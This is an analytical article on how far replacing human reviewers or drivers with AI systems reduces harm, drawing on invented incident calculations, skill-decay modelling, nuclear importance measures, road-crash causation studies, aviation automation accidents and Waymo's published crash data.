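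Now suppose the staff give their agents a fifth more work, and dangerous commands and leaks both rise by a fifth. The engineers, reassured by the new reviewer, test the backups less often, which then fail 30 percent of the time. The company loses data 120 × 0.12 × 0.30 = 4.32 times a month and suffers 6 leaks. The total is 10.32 incidents a month, slightly more than before, even though the new reviewer is much better than the old one.

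### An invented example with 1,000 incidents

In another invented example, a company has 1,000 incidents in a year, and investigators attribute 800 of them to human reviewers. The usual argument starts from a human-error share like this one. By the equation, an AI reviewer would remove 80 percent of the harm.

Of those 800 incidents, 200 would have happened even with correct review, perhaps in some cases because the agent had a second, unmonitored route to the same result. Correct review would have prevented the other 600. The AI reviewer lets through 150 of these and adds 60 new misses that lead to incidents.

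| Incidents | Human reviewer | AI reviewer | AI reviewer, 20% more hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not ascribed to reviewers | 200 | 200 | 240 |
| Ascribed to reviewers, but would have happened anyway | 200 | 200 | 240 |
| Preventable by correct review | 600 | 150 | 180 |
| From new misses | 0 | 60 | 72 |
| Total | 1,000 | 610 | 732 |
| Replacement gain | | 39% | 27% |

The gain is 39 percent, compared with the predicted 80 percent. The incidents that would have happened anyway take 20 percentage points off the prediction, the 150 shared misses take 15, and the new misses take 6. The largest deduction doesn't depend on the quality of the AI, so even a perfect reviewer would leave 400 incidents, for a gain of 60 percent.

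In the last column, the hazard flow rises by a fifth and every category of incident grows with it. If only the incidents that depend on review grew, and the other 400 stayed the same, 652 would remain and the gain would be 35 percent. If every category grew, the hazard flow would have to rise by 64 percent to cancel the gain.

Only growth caused by the replacement should count against it. If the company's work would have grown by a fifth under human reviewers too, the right comparison is 732 incidents with 1,200, and the gain is still 39 percent. The company may also care more about harm per task than about total harm. If a fifth more hazards means a fifth more finished work, the risk per task has fallen by 39 percent, and the company may think the extra work is worth 122 extra incidents, though the people who suffer them may disagree.

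### Why the hazard flow and later safeguards change

We can expect more hazards when an automated reviewer replaces a person, because agents can then do more work. A person can approve only so many commands in a day, which limits what agents can do. The 25 percent rise in pull requests that Anthropic reported suggests that people use the extra capacity automation provides.

Later safeguards can weaken because many of them are people. A company may plan for its staff to take over when the AI reviewer breaks down, but staff who no longer review may forget how. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models this loss of skill. In the model, people and an automated checker both look for a certain kind of error, and the checker is sometimes unavailable. Skill fades without practice or training, both of which cost money. The organisation chooses how much of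 each to pay for to minimise its costs plus the expected harm from errors.

The model measures how well people and checker together distinguish faulty work from sound work by a quantity called d′. Its square is a sum:

d′² = baseline evidence + human skill + contribution of the checker

If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5 percent of sound work, it detects a proportion Φ(d′ − 1.645) of errors, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The baseline is 0.25, which people without special training can manage. The weakest checker in the simulation contributes 2.25 and the strongest 16. The results below are for a checker that has worked for a long time without interruption.

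| | Weakest checker | Strongest checker |
|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 0% |
| Human skill | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest checker lets its people's skill decline because skill adds so little to detection while the checker works. By the formula above, raising skill from 0.48 to 5.12 would lift detection from 99.3 to 99.9 percent with the checker running, and from 21.5 to 75 percent with it down. Managers in the model foresee this, so they let skill decline deliberately rather than out of complacency.

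A stronger checker may still be worth having. In the simulation, the checker is out of action a fifth of the time, yet over a long history the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. The stronger checker reduces average harm but leaves the organisation with a worse fallback when it breaks down. An organisation that wants a minimum standard during breakdowns has to provide for it separately or accept more false alarms while the checker is down. Letting the false-alarm rate rise from 5 to 20 percent raises detection at the start of a breakdown from 21.5 to 50.6 percent.

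These results come from simulations and depend on several conditions. One is that a better checker makes extra human skill less valuable. In the model, this always holds if the false-alarm rate is above 2.28 percent. At lower rates, it still holds if the checker detects at least half of the errors when helped only by the baseline evidence. Some real tools instead make expert interpretation more valuable. Training or simulated cases may also replace the lost practice at a modest cost. The model excludes errors that depend on how well people can detect them, so it understates the danger from an attacker who waits for the checker to fail. It also assumes that people work alongside the checker. A company that replaces its reviewers outright ends their routine practice, however good the AI is, and has to rely on training alone.

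The closest real evidence that Gan and Gan cite is an observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4 percent afterwards. A loss of skill could explain the drop, but so could a change in effort or in the mix of patients.

Promising to retrain people after a breakdown does not solve the problem, because training takes time. If staff lose 10 percent of their skill each period and new training starts to help only after four periods, they must have 1.37 times the skill they need when the breakdown begins, so that they still have enough for the decisions they make before the training helps. Some regulators therefore require practice in advance. To keep an active licence, an American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or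 five 12-hour shifts every quarter.

### When the gain exceeds the human-error share

The safety gain can also be larger than the human-error share, although most of the adjustments so far make it smaller. The share is the most that removing human errors could prevent, but an AI reviewer may also prevent failures that nobody recorded as human errors.

Suppose investigators record a human error only when they think a competent person should have acted differently. If a reviewer approves a command that triggers an obscure software fault, the investigators will record a technical failure. A system that can test the command on a copy of the database before approving it might still catch the fault. In another invented company, investigators attribute 300 of 1,000 incidents to reviewers and 700 to technical causes. An AI reviewer prevents 250 of the 300 and 400 of the 700, but its new misses cause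 50 incidents. The total falls to 400, a 60 percent reduction, which is twice the share of incidents attributed to human error.

The formula for a fixed set of cases already allows for this, because a miss is any harmful case that a reviewer lets through, even one that nobody could have been expected to notice. A company that wants to measure the safety gain should therefore test on past technical failures as well as incidents that investigators blamed on someone.

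The safety gain from automation is more likely to exceed the share of failures attributed to human error when that share is low and the AI has information or speed that people lack. If the share is 94 percent, the gain can exceed it by at most 6 percentage points.

### The same calculation in engineering

Engineers who assess nuclear plant safety use fault trees, diagrams of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. From these they calculate importance measures, which are closely related to the excess fraction. In *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application*, Vesely and Davis (1985) developed such measures for human actions as well as equipment, so a fault tree can include a reviewer's miss alongside a failed pump.

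Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, write the total risk as aX + b. Here X is the probability that a component fails, aX is the risk from all the combinations that include its failure, and b is the risk from the rest. The component's Fussell-Vesely importance is its share of the total:

FV = aX / (aX + b)

Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined risk reduction worth for the American nuclear regulator in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*. It is the present risk divided by the risk that would remain if the component never failed, which equals (aX + b)/b, or 1/(1 − FV). In the first company with 1,000 incidents, correct review would have prevented 600, so review has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.6 and a risk reduction worth of 1,000/400, or 2.5.

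Both measures describe a perfect component. Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta (2018), in *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications*, state the assumption openly, defining the reduced risk as the level with the feature "assumed to be perfectly reliable". To forecast the effect of an imperfect replacement, we can put its failure probability, X′, in place of X. The risk falls by a(X − X′), and dividing by the total gives

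replacement gain = FV × (1 − X′/X)

In the example, the AI reviewer is responsible for 150 + 60 = 210 incidents, compared with 600 for the human. The gain is 0.6 × (1 − 210/600), or 39 percent, as before. The formula holds only if a and b stay the same, so it doesn't account for changes in the hazard flow or the later safeguards.

Vrbanić and colleagues also show a risk of relying on a single good component. Suppose the only safeguard in a system fails one time in ten. Halving its failure rate halves the risk, and so does adding a second safeguard that works only half the time. But if the main safeguard then breaks down completely, the system with the improved safeguard has no protection left, while the system with the mediocre backup still stops half the accidents. This is an argument for keeping human reviewers behind an AI reviewer, even if the humans are not very good, provided the two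 do not tend to miss the same cases.

Like human-error shares, importance measures shift when other parts of the system change. Laitonen and Niemelä describe a water line with one pump, one valve and a pipe, in which the pipe accounts for about 0.1 percent of the risk. After engineers add a second pump and valve, the pipe accounts for 47 percent, even though its reliability hasn't changed and the system fails almost 500 times less often.

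Nuclear experts have long known that importance measures are a poor basis for some decisions. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the American regulator, warned in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) that incomplete assessments of human performance distort the measures, and that a group of components can matter even when no single member does. The committee preferred to calculate how each option would change the overall risk, such as the frequency of damage to the reactor core, and to use importance measures where that calculation is too difficult.

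## Accident investigations that count human error

Road-safety investigators judge what went wrong in individual crashes, whereas engineers who calculate importance measures start from a model of how failures combine. Green's *Accident Statistics on Driver Error* traces the claims that human error lies behind more than 90 percent of road crashes to two American studies, one by Indiana University in the 1970s and the other a national survey by NHTSA from 2005 to 2007. The two studies produced nearly the same percentage, although they counted different things.

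### The Indiana study

*Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents* (Treat, Tumbas and colleagues, 1979) examined accidents in Monroe County, Indiana, at three levels of detail. Police reports and other records covered the whole county. Technicians went straight to the scenes of 2,258 accidents, where they interviewed drivers and measured skid marks. For 420 of these, a team of specialists interviewed the drivers again, inspected the vehicles in a garage and reconstructed the collision.

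A human factors expert, an automotive engineer and a reconstruction expert met to discuss each accident. They presented their evidence, and each named the causes independently before the group agreed on a common list. They defined a cause as a deficiency "without which the accident would not have occurred", and an accident could have several. Applying this definition meant considering what would have happened without the deficiency, so the team was aiming at something close to the excess fraction. It had to rely on judgement, because nobody could rerun the accident with a more attentive driver.

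The team also graded its confidence. It called a cause certain if it had no doubt, probable if it was about 80 percent confident, and possible if its confidence was between 20 and 80 percent.

| Share of the 420 accidents with each kind of cause | Certain | At least probable | At least possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.7% | 92.6% | 97.9% |
| Road and weather | 12.4% | 33.8% | 46.0% |
| Vehicle | 4.5% | 12.6% | 25.2% |

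The 92.6 percent figure that people cite includes accidents in which the team was not certain of a human cause. The team was certain in 71 percent of accidents.

The percentages for probable causes add up to 139 because many accidents had more than one kind of cause. In 57.1 percent of accidents, the only probable causes were human. In about 42 percent, the team found a probable cause in the road, the weather or the vehicle, usually alongside a human one. By the team's definition, correcting that other cause would probably have prevented the accident too, even if the driver had made the same mistake.

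David Shinar, who co-wrote the study, has complained that people often cite it for the wrong reason. In a conference discussion that Green quotes, Shinar said the study identified behaviour that, had it been different, would have prevented the accident, and "never purported to say that these are the cause of the accidents". The distinction is easy to miss because the report calls these factors causes throughout.

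### One critical reason per crash

By 2005 the Indiana data were badly out of date, and Congress authorised a national survey. NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) describes how researchers monitored police and ambulance radio and tried to reach each crash before the police had cleared the scene. They sampled 5,471 crashes from July 2005 to December 2007 and weighted them to represent about 2.2 million nationwide. A crash qualified only if emergency medical services were sent out and at least one car or other light vehicle needed a tow.

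The researchers treated each crash as "a simplified linear chain of events". They identified the critical event, which made the collision unavoidable, such as drifting out of a lane. They then chose the critical reason, which is the immediate reason for that event and often the last failure in the chain. They normally chose only one per crash, and NHTSA concedes that the choice "can be subjective". They listed anything else of interest as an associated factor, without judging whether it had contributed. When a pickup truck spun out of control and hit a minivan, for example, the associated factors included the minivan driver's conversation with a passenger.

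In the now-famous results from NHTSA's two-page fact sheet *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), researchers assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94 percent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 percent and to the road or weather in 2 percent, and could not determine it in the rest. Of the reasons assigned to drivers, 41 percent were recognition errors, such as inattention or not looking properly. Another 33 percent were decision errors, such as driving too fast or misjudging a gap, and 11 percent were performance errors, such as overcorrecting. Falling asleep and similar failures made up 7 percent, and other errors 8 percent.

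The 94 percent for drivers is close to Indiana's 92.6 percent, but the two studies differ widely on other causes. The Indiana team found a probable cause in the road or weather in 34 percent of accidents, while the national researchers assigned the critical reason there in 2 percent. Roads had not improved enough to explain that gap. The Indiana team could name every cause it found, whereas the national researchers usually had to pick the one closest to the crash. If a driver brakes late on a wet road with worn tyres, the late braking comes last, so the national researchers would attribute the whole crash to the driver.

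The share of crashes attributed to vehicles also fell, from 13 percent to 2 percent. Cars may have become more reliable in the thirty years between the studies. But NHTSA warns that the national researchers may also have missed internal faults, because they looked only at the outside of vehicles, while the Indiana engineers inspected them in a garage.

The crash with the minivan shows how the choice of a single critical reason can decide whether a crash is attributed to the driver. The pickup's driver was trying to overtake in the rain when she felt the back of the truck slip. Its rear tyres had only 1/32 of an inch of tread left. NHTSA uses the case to illustrate a vehicle deficiency, but the recorded critical reason is a driver's decision error, driving too fast for the conditions. Mueller (2022), in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, describes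 a similar crash from the same survey. A Toyota with no tread on its rear tyres slid on standing water and hit a utility pole. The researcher also noted that this driver was going too fast for the conditions, but gave the tyres as the critical reason. The two vehicles' rear tyres differed by less than a millimetre of tread, but only the pickup's crash counts towards the 94 percent.

### From a fact sheet to an argument for automation

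The 2015 fact sheet warns against treating the critical reason as the crash's cause or as a finding of fault. The 2008 report to Congress gave much the same warning.

NHTSA did not follow its own warning. FleetOwner's *The 94% number* (2016) reports that Mark Rosekind, then the agency's head, said a human mistake was the "critical factor" in 94 percent of fatal crashes, and that he also supported autonomous vehicles. NHTSA wrote on its 2018 web page *Automated Vehicles for Safety* that "94 percent of serious crashes are due to human error" and that automated vehicles could "remove human error from the crash equation". The phrase "due to" presented the last event in a chain as the cause. Calling the crashes "fatal" or "serious" was wrong or at best imprecise, because 48 percent of the drivers in the survey were unhurt and fewer than 1 percent died.

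State agencies copied the argument. According to Streetsblog's *The 94% Solution* (2020), Ohio's transport department wrote that once automated vehicles arrive, human error "can then be omitted" from the crash equation, citing NHTSA. Utah's transport department used the 94 percent figure in promotional videos for autonomous vehicles.

In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates American transport accidents, publicly objected to NHTSA's continued use of the statistic. Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading* reports that she called this use "dangerous" and that NHTSA promised to change the wording. NHTSA removed the figure within days, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022).

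Homendy's main complaint, in the Streetsblog interview, was that the number excuses road designers, carmakers and regulators from responsibility. That argument would stand even if driverless cars prevented every crash. She also objected that autonomous vehicle companies had used the figure to claim "Our car will just fix it". NASA's *True or False? 94% of Traffic Crashes Are Due to Human Error* (2023), a notice for one of her lectures, adds that even automated systems are "not immune" to human error. Homendy offered no percentage of her own, and her criticism also applies to her own agency, the NTSB. Green cites a 2009 review by Holden of 27 NTSB investigations, 26 of which attributed the accident to a person.

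NHTSA's current page on automated vehicles no longer includes the 94 percent figure. It still says that automated driving will remove the human driver from the events leading up to a crash. That is true by definition, and it is much less likely to mislead without a number beside it.

### The threshold for an error

Forty years after the Indiana study, Shinar returned to the subject in *Crash causes, countermeasures, and safety policy implications* (2019), arguing that the figure of about 90 percent is due to a "threshold bias" and that the investigators who decide which causes to look for "are biased in different ways".

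The Indiana study's standards suggest how a threshold can produce a high figure for human error. The team compared each driver with an alert, sober person who practises good defensive driving, a standard that most people probably fall below at some point on an ordinary trip. It compared each vehicle only with the normal manufacturing standards of the day. Treat and colleagues admitted that these standards were somewhat arbitrary, and wrote that they would have listed many more vehicle faults if they had expected every car to have anti-lock, radar-assisted brakes.

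Green makes a related distinction between a response that was humanly possible and one that was likely. Suppose 100 drivers run into the car ahead, and each would have avoided the collision by braking within one second. Fifty took between 1 and 1.5 seconds to brake, 40 took between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds, and 10 took longer. An investigator who considers any reaction time up to 2.5 seconds normal will attribute 10 percent of the crashes to human error. One who expects drivers to react within 1.5 seconds will attribute 50 percent, and one who asks only whether a person could have braked in time will attribute all of them. An automatic brake that reacts in half a second would prevent all 100 crashes, whichever standard the investigator uses.

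The effect of investigators' outlook is harder to separate from the effect of the information they had. The Indiana technicians found a probable vehicle cause in 9.1 percent of the accidents they investigated, compared with 12.6 percent for the specialists, whose team included an automotive engineer. An engineer may be more inclined to suspect the brakes, but the specialists also inspected the car in a garage.

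### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. This hindsight bias affects anyone who investigates accidents. Treat and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in which people rated an outcome of a case as more likely if they believed it had happened, whether or not it had. The belief also changed which details they considered relevant, and they were largely unaware of its influence.

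An accident investigator always knows the outcome. A driver's two-second glance at a phone looks decisive after a crash, although the same driver may have glanced at it a hundred times without consequence. Hindsight could make any cause look more important, including worn tyres, but it probably inflates the human share most because it is easy to imagine the driver looking up. Treat and colleagues accepted that this bias limits what their figures can predict. They wrote that removing a factor would not necessarily eliminate the percentage of accidents that investigators attributed to it after the fact.

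Witnesses' memories are also unreliable. In another experiment that the Indiana report describes, Loftus and Palmer showed people a film of a staged collision with no broken glass and asked whether they had seen any. More people said yes when the question described the cars as smashing into each other than as hitting each other. The Indiana team included a psychologist who knew about such effects, but the report says the team probably did not overcome them all.

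### Causes and remedies

Shinar's 2019 paper also argues that a remedy need not be directly linked to the stated cause of a crash. Even if 90 percent of crashes come from human behaviour, it does not follow that 90 percent of the remedies should try to change that behaviour. The Indiana team had made the same point. Inattention is a human cause, but better brake lights or automatic radar brakes might be the best way to deal with it. By the same reasoning, a driverless car might prevent crashes that investigators blamed on the weather, for example by slowing down more in fog than people do.

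The road-safety researcher Ezra Hauer is harsher about the studies themselves. In *Crash causation and prevention*, Hauer (2020) observes that case-by-case investigations consistently find that road users are one of the causes of almost every crash and the only cause of most. He calls this a "quasi-finding" that gives "false respectability" to policies aimed mainly at road users. His criticism has some merit, because nearly every crash involves a driver, and an investigator who asks whether the driver could have acted differently will nearly always answer yes. Hauer still thinks we need to know how often various causes arise to judge how promising a remedy is, but only if investigators define "cause" appropriately.

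Shinar and Hauer (2024) introduce a journal special issue whose contributors often reach different conclusions. In that introduction, *Crash causation, countermeasures, and policy*, they ask whether in-depth studies of crash causes are helpful at all.

### How many crashes better sensing would prevent

The case files are more useful when researchers ask which crashes a particular kind of machine would have avoided. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby did this with the national survey in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (2020). All three worked at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They sorted the drivers' errors into five categories, and a crash could involve more than one.

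If driverless cars perceived hazards better than people and could never be drunk, ill or asleep, but otherwise made the same choices and mistakes as human drivers, they would avoid any crash that involved an incapacitated driver and any crash in which the only errors were errors of perception.

| Type of error | Examples | Share of all crashes | Result with driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving, with no other type | Distraction, noticing a hazard too late | 23% | Avoided |
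| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, sleep | 10% | Avoided |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, following too closely | 41% | Could remain |
| Execution and performance | Wrong evasive manoeuvre, overcorrection | 23% | Could remain |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another driver's next move | 17% | Could remain |

The avoided crashes add up to 33 percent, leaving 67 percent that could still happen. The three types of error that could remain add up to more than 67 percent because some crashes involved more than one type. A crash in which the driver was both speeding and looking at a phone falls into the 67 percent, since a car with perfect sensors might still speed. The 67 percent also includes some crashes the researchers considered unavoidable, such as those that followed a blowout.

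Some of the assumptions favour driverless cars. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains that the researchers assumed every vehicle would drive itself, and that avoiding even the 33 percent would take perfect sensors and systems that never malfunction. The files also could not contain any crash that only a machine would have. IIHS mentions the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Its system had trouble identifying her at first, then failed to predict that she would cross its path, and then failed to take the right evasive action.

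The assumption that driverless cars would speed and break the law as often as people do has a much larger effect, and it lowers the estimate. PAVE, an autonomous vehicle industry coalition, attacked the assumption on the day IIHS announced the results. PAVE's *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020) argues that without it, the study implies that the cars would prevent 72 percent of crashes. Automotive Fleet's *Industry Group Disputes IIHS Study on Life-Saving Potential of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports PAVE's point that no developer had hinted at letting riders trade safety for speed.

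PAVE's figure can be roughly reconstructed from the crashes that could remain. Those with speeding make up 23 percent of all crashes and those with illegal manoeuvres 15 percent, and adding both to the original 33 percent gives 71 percent. This sum is somewhat too high, because it counts crashes with both factors twice and assumes that a law-abiding car would not have crashed for some other reason, such as misjudging a gap. A car that also kept its distance and made no other planning errors would avoid at most 74 percent of crashes (33 + 41). To avoid many more, it would have to be better than people at predicting what others will do and at controlling the vehicle.

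The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested. Mueller and colleagues concluded that designers would have to put safety ahead of riders' preferences when the two conflict, and never claimed that driverless cars must drive like people. PAVE replied that designers already intended to prioritize safety. The same survey yields 33, 72 or 94 percent, depending on whether one imagines a car that only sees better, one that also obeys the law, or one that makes no errors at all. None of these figures describes a car that anyone had tested. GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* reports that IIHS later found Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, so the 33 percent figure was clearly too low for them.

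### Shipping's 80 percent

Shipping has a similar statistic, which attributes 80 percent of accidents to human error. Wróbel (2021) tried to find its source and calls it a myth in the paper's title, *Searching for the origins of the myth*.

A shipowner thinking of replacing the officer on watch with software should ask the same questions about the 80 percent figure as about the 94 percent figure: whether investigators could name several causes or only one, what standard of seamanship they expected from the officer, and whose errors they counted. Poor maintenance by a shore crew is also human error, but software on the bridge would not prevent it.

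### What the case files can support

Case files are a good guide to where people are involved in crashes and what they were doing at the time. NHTSA designed its survey partly to help engineers develop crash-avoidance technology. NHTSA reports that about 36 percent of the vehicles with a critical reason were turning or crossing at an intersection, 22 percent ran off the edge of the road and 11 percent drifted over a lane line. An engineer can reasonably conclude that intersection warning systems apply to more crashes than lane-departure warning systems. But finding out how many of those crashes either system would prevent requires testing it.

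The cause assigned to a crash may have little to do with whether an automated driver would have avoided it, so the effect of replacing the driver is even harder to forecast. In one case from the survey, a woman drove into an intersection without stopping because leaves and branches completely covered the stop sign. The researcher assigned the critical reason to the road, so the crash is not part of the 94 percent. A driverless car with a stored map of stop signs would probably have stopped. The crash of the pickup with worn tyres is part of the 94 percent, but a driverless pickup with the same tyres could also have lost its grip there unless its software slowed down more for the rain than the human driver did.

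## Safety records after automation in aircraft and driverless cars

Industrial plants and airlines automated much of their operators' work decades before robotaxis. Psychologists who studied the results doubted that automation simply removes human error, and some notorious accidents supported their doubts. Driverless cars have a shorter but much better measured record, and so far the safety gain is large.

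### What automation leaves to people

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the people who run industrial plants. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate every task they can. The operator is left with the tasks that designers could not automate, which often include the hardest, and has to take over when the machine fails. Taking over well requires practised skill and knowledge of the plant's recent behaviour, and operators get both from running it by hand. Automation therefore makes the remaining human work harder while removing the practice that prepares people for it.

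*De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (Shukla, Bui and colleagues, 2025) summarises this argument and the research that followed it. In one of its examples, a flight crew who had come to rely on automated settings did not notice that their plane was 70 miles off course. The paper also describes a "monitoring paradox", in which a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than people, then asks a person to check that it is doing the job properly.

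Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Sidney Dekker, who studied pilots and other operators, raised a broader objection. Engineers had long listed what humans and machines each do better and assigned tasks accordingly. The three researchers called the assumption behind such lists the substitution myth. Shukla and colleagues describe it as the belief that a machine can take over a human task without changing the rest of the system. A pilot with an autopilot steers less, but has to program it, monitor it and notice when it does something unexpected. Each of these new tasks can go wrong, although we can't infer from the objection how often they will.

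### Accidents that needed the automation

On 20 January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Its autopilot could descend at a chosen angle or a chosen vertical speed, and pilots set both with the same knob. The most likely explanation, which investigators could not confirm, is that the crew meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in vertical speed mode. In that mode the digits 33 meant 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as fast as the crew intended.

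Pilots flying by hand can descend too steeply, but only automation lets them do so by entering the right number in the wrong mode. An investigator could still fairly record an accident caused this way as pilot error. Automation therefore made possible some of the errors counted in aviation's human-error share, and a forecaster who assumes that more automation would remove all the harm in that share gets the direction of the effect partly wrong.

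The Boeing 737 MAX introduced a different failure. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, recount how Boeing added a subsystem and argued to regulators that its good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety. In the MAX, the subsystem was software that could push the nose down without a command from the crew. This version had important differences from the tanker's, which pilots did not know about. In October 2018 and again in March 2019, a false reading from a single sensor made the software push the nose down repeatedly, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the fleet for well over a year.

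On an older 737, the same faulty sensor would have set off distracting and potentially dangerous false warnings, but it would not have moved the controls. The tanker's record was also evidence about a different system.

Kroll and colleagues stress that accidents can happen when every component works as intended. That probably describes the Strasbourg crash better than the 737 MAX crashes, in which a sensor failed.

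### Airline safety over the same decades

Neither accident shows that automation made flying more dangerous overall. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated that a passenger's risk of being killed fell 97 percent, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. Over those decades, cockpit automation grew from fairly simple autopilots into computers that can fly most of a journey.

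Engines also became more reliable, airlines trained crews to question a captain's mistakes, and investigators learned from earlier crashes. Systems that warn pilots of nearby terrain spread too. These are a kind of automation, but they assist the pilot instead of replacing anyone. We can't tell from the overall trend how much of the decline in accidents each change produced.

Airliners also kept their pilots, so the trend is encouraging evidence about automation that works alongside people, but much weaker evidence of what would happen without them.

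### Waymo's crash record

Robotaxis remove the driver, and Waymo publishes enough data to compare its results with human driving. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its safety page compares its crashes per million miles with a benchmark for human drivers on surface streets in the same places.

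| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The published reductions imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, 80 with an airbag deployment and 183 with any injury. The intervals in the last column come from a simple calculation that allows for chance in those counts but treats the human benchmark as exact.

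All three outcomes count crashes regardless of who was at fault, and include injuries to anyone involved, such as a cyclist or someone in another car. "Serious" means the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. If Waymo cannot get the police report in time, it marks the crash as unknown, and the total is so small that three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to 90 percent.

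The results have been stable as the service has grown. At 170.7 million miles, in December 2025, Waymo reported reductions of 92, 83 and 82 percent for the same outcomes. Those figures imply that its cars had already been in about 3 serious crashes. They seem to have been in no others over the next 100 million miles, where the benchmark predicts about 20, although some police reports may still be outstanding.

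### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers calculate a benchmark crash rate from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. They count only passenger vehicles on surface streets, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so an unweighted city average would make a robotaxi that mostly drives downtown look less safe than it is.

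Comparisons of crash rates also have to count the same thing for driverless cars and human drivers. According to Waymo, American police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's rate is the number of its cars in crashes divided by the miles they drove, so the comparable measure is crashed vehicles per mile. Comparing it with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

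Under-reporting, by contrast, biases the comparison against Waymo. Waymo must report every crash in which someone alleges an injury, but NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. To allow for this, Waymo raises the benchmark for any injury from about 2.6 to 3.77, which increases the estimated reduction from 74 to 82 percent. The national estimate may be wrong for these cities, but the reduction is large even without the correction. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage.

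Waymo no longer publishes a comparison with human drivers for minor-damage crashes. According to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), NHTSA changed the reporting rules in June 2025 so that companies must report some kinds of minor crash more often than others, and no data on human drivers follow the same pattern. The company had also stopped displaying results for all police-reported crashes, citing poor records of damage-only crashes in California. Both reasons are sensible, but the outcomes still on display are the more favourable ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's comparison at 7.1 million miles found 80 percent fewer injury crashes but only 55 percent fewer police-reported ones.

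The comparison between Waymo and human drivers doesn't correct for some differences. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data aren't broken down by hour, so the benchmark can't be matched to the times when Waymo drives. None of the cities has much snow. Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, and newer cars have better safety equipment.

The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over about 25 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

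### An independent count

IIHS, the insurers' research body, has checked Waymo's record by another method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports that companies operating automated cars had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes during manual driving, and incidents such as running over small debris, which left 736 crashes. Ignoring the cars' expensive sensors and company markings, they judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22 percent of these crashes to the police.

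Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. That is a reduction of 68 percent (95 percent interval, 60 to 75 percent). For crashes with a nonfatal injury, the reduction is 81 percent (68 to 89 percent).

The injury result is almost the same as Waymo's 82 percent, although the underlying rates differ. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 because they did not add unreported crashes or give extra weight to dense districts. But they also counted fewer Waymo injuries, because they excluded incidents too minor for most people to report. Since such different methods gave nearly the same result, it is less likely that either group's choices produced it.

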